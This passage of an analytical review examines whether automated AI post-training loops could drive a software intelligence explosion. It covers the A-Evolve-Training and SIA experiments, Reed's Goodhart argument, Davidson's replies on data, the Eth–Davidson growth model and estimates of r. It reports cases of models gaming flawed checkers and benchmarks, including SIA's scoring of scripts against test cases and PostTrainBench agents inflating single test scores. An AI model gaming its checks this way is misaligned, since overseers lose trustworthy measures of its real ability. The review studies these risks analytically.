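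Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery by the loop, but it was helped by rules that people had written and the supervising agent could not change. Under those rules, the leaderboard outranked the internal score, and a gap between the two was a warning sign. Without the leaderboard, the loop would have recorded round three as its most successful. The agents worked out which puzzles caused the gap and how to respond.

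The gain of 0.01 in round four may also be random variation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the finding comes from one campaign that nobody has repeated. The leaderboard confirms the final score, but only the researchers have vouched for the agents' independence and the account of round three. They also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human result for comparison and make no claim about the quality of those models.

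### Changing the program as well as the weights

An agent's performance also depends on the program around the model, which supplies its instructions and tools and reads its answers. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), from the company Hexo Labs, describes a loop that changes both the program and the model's weights. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 studied the records of each run by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, then either rewrote the program or chose an RL algorithm and trained a small set of added weights. On all three tasks, Claude began with the program and turned to the weights once progress had stalled.

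| Task | First version | Program changes only | Program and weights | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speed score for a GPU routine | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Removing noise from gene-expression data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

All these results come from Hexo Labs' own tests, and they are weaker than they look. On the legal task, gpt-oss-120b wrote classification scripts, and its training reward came from running those scripts on the test cases. The 70.1% therefore doesn't measure performance on unseen cases. On the gene-expression task, the first trained version added two lines of code that round the results to non-negative whole numbers. This correction was useful, but Hebbar and colleagues call it trivially correct, and a better prompt might have produced it. They also didn't give the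 untrained model as many attempts as the trained one had during RL, so some of the gain may have come from extra search.

Hebbar and colleagues warn that changing both the program and the model may make it easier to exploit a flawed checker. The program adapts to the current model, the model trains on data that the program helped produce, and both are optimized for the same fixed score. The combined system can do well on that score but break when either part changes. In their loop, as in A-Evolve-Training, the trained model does not take over the research.

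### Reed's Goodhart argument

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that such failures would limit any loop cut off from the world. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre to get better and better test scores without gaining the general ability the tests are supposed to measure.

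Reed starts from the observation that models get good at what they can practise. Companies now create much of that practice by hand. According to Mechanize, a company that builds RL tasks, one engineer may spend a week on a task that corrects a single failure in a leading model. If RL gave models broad abilities, he would expect companies to need less of this piecemeal work.

He argues that the data needed to practice most jobs doesn't exist. The internet has a lot of writing about how to run a company or play a board game, but few step-by-step records of people doing either. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text is the work. Learning from fewer examples would not help if there are no relevant examples.

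Reed thinks simulation would not solve the problem either, because the agents could not tell whether the simulation was right. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. More speculatively, he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that some information, such as what customers will want from a new product, does not exist until people make choices in a market, so even a perfect simulator could not supply it in advance. Reed concludes that most new abilities will come from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

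The argument is weaker for AI research than for most other work. An AI company does AI research every day and can see whether its models train well, and Reed accepts that companies benefit from being their own customers for coding tools. A loop could therefore become very good at AI research before it was good at medicine or management. A-Evolve-Training supports both sides, because its internal score became misleading but the agents had a second measure that exposed the problem.

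### Davidson's reply on data

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the argument for a software intelligence explosion with Eth, addresses objections of this kind in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He accepts that data shortages could considerably delay the automation of AI research, because the internet has plenty of code but little that demonstrates good research judgement. Once AI can match human researchers, he expects data problems to slow an explosion but not stop it.

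One problem is what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data companies can get from human experts and things people have built. Below this level, companies can improve their data by filtering text, paying specialists to demonstrate their work, or asking a model to rebuild existing software. Above it, AI systems must create better examples than any they have seen. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, because a model can produce a better demonstration by thinking for longer, and because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

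He argues that the extra difficulty would slow every later step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But this conclusion depends on the slowdown staying constant. If the steps instead took 1.5, 3 and 6 times their original lengths, each would last 18 months and progress would no longer accelerate.

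The self-training experiments give some reason to doubt that the penalty is constant. At least 94% of R-Quest's questions were valid from round four onwards, yet its later rounds added almost nothing. This is weak evidence about a system capable of AI research, since it comes from a four-billion-parameter model practising mathematics. Davidson's evidence is also indirect. He notes that data in many areas is already close to the human ceiling and that progress there may not have slowed, which would suggest a small effect.

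His second problem is a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer, the standard design for language models, from millions of human-written explanations and programs. A technique that AI systems had just invented would have no such literature, so the systems might understand it less well than the human method it replaced. They could write the missing material themselves, but a few papers would not be enough, because current models need many varied examples to learn a concept. Davidson would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of an explosion.

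For work outside AI research, he relies on the loop to invent a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples. He argues that learning algorithms carry over well to unfamiliar tasks, where trained networks often fail. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. Agents could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then test it on unfamiliar games or accounting software. This is a reasonable answer to Reed's claim that isolated researchers would have no way to compare learning algorithms.

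Davidson still expects AI systems to need data from real workplaces. He calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in a job. He and Reed therefore agree that an isolated data centre would not contain everything needed for most jobs. They disagree about how much outside data a much better learner would need and about how quickly companies could collect it.

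### Learning algorithms and a fixed base model

Davidson lists four ways to make AI learn from less data: better algorithms for training from scratch, better learning from material in the prompt, synthetic data, and entirely new approaches to AI. A loop confined to post-training cannot use the first, because it never trains a model from scratch. It could discover a better way to pretrain a model but could not apply it. It also could not use an approach that replaced current language models, because that would require a new base model.

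A loop confined to post-training can still use synthetic data, and it can somewhat improve how a model learns from the prompt by teaching it to make better use of examples and notes. But Davidson thinks major progress in this kind of learning will probably require models to store and build on internal representations that are not words. No experiment in these sources shows whether post-training could add that ability to a base model that learned to predict text.

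The paradigm tax could also be larger with a fixed base model. The model's pretrained knowledge of AI research would stop at its original cutoff date while the loop kept inventing new post-training methods. Each round would have to teach the new methods through fine-tuning or supply them in the prompt. If teaching a concept took a large and varied body of text, the loop would move towards the extreme loose version, in which post-training amounts to more pretraining. The tax might be small if the new methods were variations on familiar ones, but the gains might be smaller too.

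Davidson's argument is about loops that can change every part of AI software, so even if it is correct, it doesn't show that a loop confined to post-training would accelerate.

### Breadth through automated task building

Some commentators expect automation to help mainly by widening the range of subjects on which models receive RL. On this view, RLVR makes a model strong in the subjects it covers, while in other subjects the model stays at roughly the level it reached in pretraining. People can build good practice tasks for only a limited number of subjects, but agents could build them for many more, including specialities too narrow for any company to assign an engineer to.

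Agents could achieve this gain without brilliant ideas. If an agent could build in an hour a task that takes a Mechanize engineer a 40-hour week, it would build 40 tasks in the same working time. Practice in one subject can also improve performance in another. Absolute Zero's programming tasks raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's mathematics average by 15 points, and R-Quest's mathematics questions raised Qwen3-4B-Base's coding average by nearly four.

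However, each new subject needs a reliable way to check answers. Without one, a model that supplies both the questions and the answers can decline, as R-Zero did. Agents could write separate checking programs, but errors in those programs would reward the wrong behaviour. The base model also has to be at least partly familiar with the subject, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue found with their school problems.

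Adding subjects would not necessarily make progress accelerate. If every subject took the same effort to add, and training on it improved the agents only in that subject, a loop could keep improving at a steady rate for years. Progress would accelerate only if training on some subjects made the agents better at building tasks for the others, or at AI research in general. With ten times as many subjects on fixed hardware, each would also get only a tenth as much RL compute, so the loop would have to rely on practice in one subject improving the others.

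## The growth model of a software intelligence explosion, applied to post-training alone

Davidson argues that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it. His argument depends on a growth model of AI software as a whole, which he and Eth published in March 2025. In the model, better software supplies more research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort to find. Progress accelerates if the first effect outweighs the second.

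### From papers to doublings

Eth and Davidson start with a toy example in which a fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Progress depends only on the number of papers. After two papers, an AI researcher needs half as much computing power, so the same hardware can run two. After efficiency doubles again, it can run four.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
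|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Slowing case: papers needed | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Slowing case: months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Accelerating case: papers needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Accelerating case: months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

In the slowing case, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, but only twice as many researchers are writing them, so the doubling takes 50% longer. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers and 25% less time. If that pattern never changed, infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total, and efficiency would become infinite. Eth and Davidson don't expect this, because physical limits would slow progress first.

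The general model replaces papers with cumulative research effort. It also includes gains in ability, which count as one doubling if they add as much to AI's total cognitive output as running twice as many copies would. Since r is the number of software doublings for each doubling of cumulative effort, one software doubling requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as much AI labour is available to do it, so the time taken changes by a factor of

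2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is 1, this factor is 1 and every doubling takes the same time. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In the table, the slowing case has an r of about 0.63 and the accelerating case about 1.71.

The rule generously assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and they need compute for experiments. A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), therefore multiplies the exponent by a number p, with a central guess of 0.3. The threshold stays at 1, but the pace changes much more gradually. With r at 1.4, each doubling takes 18% less time than the last under the simple rule, but only 6% less if p is 0.3.

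### How high r might be

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research behind it grew. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI put r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For AI software as a whole, Eth and Davidson guessed 1 to 4, which they lowered to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays constant.

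The follow-up sets out a similar estimate step by step.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further improvements | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

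Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the final figure and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. Several of the adjustments are rough judgements, and changing any one of them could move the central estimate to the other side of 1.

Forethought multiplied its estimate by about 1.45 to include post-training. Without that adjustment, the same calculation would give about 0.8, so post-training may be what makes a loop that can change all AI software accelerate. But Forethought also warned that returns to post-training might diminish strongly if base models stayed fixed, as they always do in a loop confined to post-training.

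### Post-training's share of progress

Neither work estimates r for post-training alone, but a hypothetical example can show how it depends on post-training's share of progress. Suppose research effort doubles ten times while software doubles 14 times, so that r is 1.4. Suppose also that post-training supplies half of the progress, or seven doublings, and always takes the same fraction of the effort. The effort behind post-training then also doubles ten times, so its r is 7/10, or 0.7.

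More generally, if post-training supplies a share s of all software progress, its r is 1.4s. That r is above 1 only if s exceeds 1/1.4, or about 71%.

| Post-training's share of progress | r for post-training | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.42 | 2.6 times as long |
| 50% | 0.70 | 1.35 times as long |
| 71% | 1.00 | the same |
| 90% | 1.26 | 0.87 times as long |
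| 100% | 1.40 | 0.82 times as long |

The share of progress that post-training must supply depends on r for software as a whole. It is 83% if r is 1.2 and half if r is 2. Moving every agent from pretraining research to post-training would not change these figures. With more agents working on it, the loop would start faster, but improvements would get harder to find at the same rate.

Forethought's factor of 1.45 implies that post-training's share is about 31%, since it would contribute 0.45 of every 1.45 doublings. At that share, post-training alone would accelerate only if r for all software were above 3.2, which is near the top of Forethought's range. The true share could be higher when compute stops growing, because experiments are, in Forethought's view, much less of a bottleneck for post-training than for pretraining. It may also have risen since 2025, as companies spent more on reinforcement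 learning.

### A loop that accelerates and then stops

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how far it can go. Suppose a confined loop does have an r of 1.4, its first doubling takes one month, and the base model limits the total gain to five doublings, a 32-fold improvement. The doublings then take about 30, 25, 20, 17 and 14 days, and the loop stops after three and a half months. Someone watching in the third month would see each doubling arrive faster than the last and would have no warning of the limit.

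An abrupt stop is unlikely, and Forethought instead lets r fall by an equal amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. Under that rule, the third doubling in the same example is the fastest, at about 0.76 months, and progress then slows visibly, with the fifth doubling taking 1.5 months. The whole 32-fold gain takes about five months.

A loop with a low r can eventually overtake one with a high r if its ceiling is higher. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling again takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so five take about ten months. But if this loop has no nearby limit, it completes a sixth doubling after 14 months, and the accelerating loop never does. A confined loop can therefore have both a short period of accelerating, very fast progress and a low ceiling, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

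*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such a "growth spurt" can end. First, the part that AI improves may already be near its limit. For example, if code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Second, progress may also depend on a part that AI does not improve. If a job has two 50-hour steps, making one of them ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and making it instantaneous cuts the total only to 50.

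This description fits the confined loop well, since the base model is a part that the agents never improve, though Cunningham and colleagues do not apply it to post-training. They expect AI to help most where results take little effort to verify, and their example is drawing out abilities a model already has. They expect less help with model architectures, which take a lot of resources to test and which a confined loop couldn't change anyway.

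Nobody has measured how many doublings a fixed base model allows, so five is only an example. Fitted RL asymptotes don't give this number, because they describe test scores under one recipe. Forethought guesses that the efficiency of AI software as a whole could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (about 20 to 53 doublings) after AI can automate research. It bases this range mostly on how much less compute a model would need to learn from scratch. It compares AI training with a human lifetime of learning, then considers better data and better learning algorithms than the brain's. A confined loop never trains a new base model, so it could make only some of these gains.

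### No pretraining between generations

The main advantage of a confined loop is that it never has to wait for pretraining. Eth and Davidson regard training time and limited compute for experiments as the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion.

They suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If better algorithms made a two-month run 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If each run is shorter than the last, training time need not stop progress from accelerating, though the compute saved by shorter runs can't also be used to improve models. Forethought simulated this kind of retraining and found that its main conclusions held.

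A confined loop doesn't require this trade. In the example with five doublings, it reaches its full gain in three and a half months, about as long as one pretraining run for a leading model. A company could therefore run the loop to its limit while it trained the next base model, then start again on the new one. This may be the most realistic use of such a loop. But the company's progress over several years would then depend on pretraining again.

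Post-training takes time too. In the same example, the third doubling takes only 20 days and the fifth takes 14, so a loop that needed 21-day runs like Lambert's could not keep to the schedule. Its agents would have to shorten the runs or rely on better prompts and tools.

The compute needed per experiment may also fall faster in a confined loop. *Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production* argues that the compute needed for an experiment with a fixed number of steps on an existing model falls in proportion to the compute needed to run AI workers. It falls more slowly for experiments that train a model from scratch, so on fixed hardware those experiments would have to become smaller relative to the leading models. But a confined loop could lose much of this advantage if RL keeps making the model's answers longer.

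### What post-training gained in the past

Researchers sometimes describe a post-training improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would otherwise have to increase training compute to get the same result. If a model with a new technique performs as well as one trained without it on five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues collected such estimates in a 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. In a February 2026 article on software progress, Anson Ho of Epoch AI summarises the result as a gain of 5 to 30 for most individual techniques. Eth and Davidson add that the gain was occasionally around 100 in particular domains. Another estimate in Ho's article puts the gain for early reasoning models at roughly 10 on tests such as GPQA and MATH.

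These figures suggest that post-training can substitute for a great deal of pretraining, but they are a poor guide to what a loop could add now. A technique with a gain of 5 on one kind of task may give no gain on another. Two techniques with gains of 5 give a combined gain of 25 only if they improve different things, but a worked example in the prompt and fine-tuning on similar examples may both fix the same formatting problem. A company that starts a loop today has already adopted the techniques that worked in 2023, so the agents would have to find new ones. Forethought similarly notes that its own model ignores the easy improvements that weaker AI systems will probably have found before research is fully automated.

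Estimating r also requires the rate of improvement, which is hardly known for post-training. Of the seven estimates of software progress that Ho collected, four mostly cover pretraining, and two describe single techniques or the arrival of reasoning models. The only annual rate for post-training is a factor of three from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning. The basic obstacle is that companies publish too little about their post-training compute.

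The rate of progress is very uncertain even for software as a whole. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about ten each year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. He adds that tests may exaggerate progress because companies train their models to do well on them. This is a particular problem for post-training, since agents in PostTrainBench could raise a model's score on one test without making it better at anything else.

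### Improvements that depend on scale

Much of what researchers have measured as software progress may have come from increases in training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), as described in Epoch AI's article, compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Increasing the scale of training made the Transformer's advantage four times as large without any new ideas.

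If the trend continued up to 10^23 operations, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold. Most of that comes from the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so this is a very long extrapolation from small models. But if it is roughly right, calculations of r that attribute all software progress to research effort overstate how much research achieves when compute is constant.

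Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which ability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more unless T also grows.

Post-training techniques can depend on scale in a similar way. Ho points out that training on human preferences and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4. Some past progress in post-training therefore probably came from better base models, which made the techniques more effective. A confined loop would have no new base models, so the share s in the earlier calculation should include only the progress that would have happened without them. This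 could be much less than post-training's apparent share.

Davidson accepts the general point in his 2026 Forethought article on data. He writes that if algorithmic progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve too, and this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. Halving Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 would give 0.6. But this may count part of the effect twice, because the estimate already includes a reduction from 3 to 1.7 for hardware that stops growing in scale. If the 3 were halved instead, the final estimate would be about 1.05, almost exactly at the threshold.

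The evidence from past advances mostly supports the sceptics. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reviewed the literature and found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their model, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, which they acknowledge is contestable.

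Past research may also be a poor guide because researchers had no reason to look for algorithms that work well on constant compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems with fixed compute might turn to methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence can support an argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the growth model.

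Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, but he still sees one way around the problem. If much of the progress came from better data, agents might achieve an explosion just by building better RL environments, the practice tasks on which models train. A loop confined to post-training could do this. But he doesn't know how far it could go, the value of better data might also depend on scale, and data beyond human quality would be harder to produce.

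### Whether AI research already speeds itself up

Eth and Davidson's model begins when AI can do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers led by Tom Cunningham of the evaluation organisation METR, estimate how strong the feedback is before then. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
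- the response of research effort to more capable AI
- the response of AI capabilities to more efficient algorithms

Progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if the product is above 1. In Eth and Davidson's model, doubling software doubles research effort, so the last two quantities multiply to 1 and whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research. While people still do much of the work, the last two quantities can be far lower.

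Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The index has risen by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, or 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e (about 2.7). The product is therefore above 1 if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

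They estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. An increase of 9% per point compounds to a factor of about four over 16 points, while 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. On these figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by a little under 50%, while Eth and Davidson's model assumes 100%.

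Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Engineers' productivity overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs chips. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each additional point has probably been growing.

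The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. But effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. They cite an OpenAI report from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

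The same method gives an ambiguous result for post-training. If Anthropic's informal figure of a threefold improvement each year is right, and the effort behind post-training also triples, the return is 1 and the threshold is 15%. If half of that progress depended on better base models, a loop confined to post-training would have a return of 0.5 and a threshold of about 31%. No published data show which estimate is closer to the truth.

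AI companies have published other measures of how much AI contributes to their research, and most of them have risen quickly. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared AI and human decisions about the next step in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

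But more code doesn't produce proportionally more research progress, and the companies chose these measures and collected the data themselves. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times. None of these figures separates post-training from other research.

Another METR study, from July 2026, directly measured how much agents achieve as they spend more. The agent had to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and the costs included running the agent and its experiments. It found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People paid about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run, and the task concerns pretraining. If agents' progress on post-training also levelled off this quickly, extra copies of the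 same agent would add little, and the loop could continue only if each round made the agents better at research.
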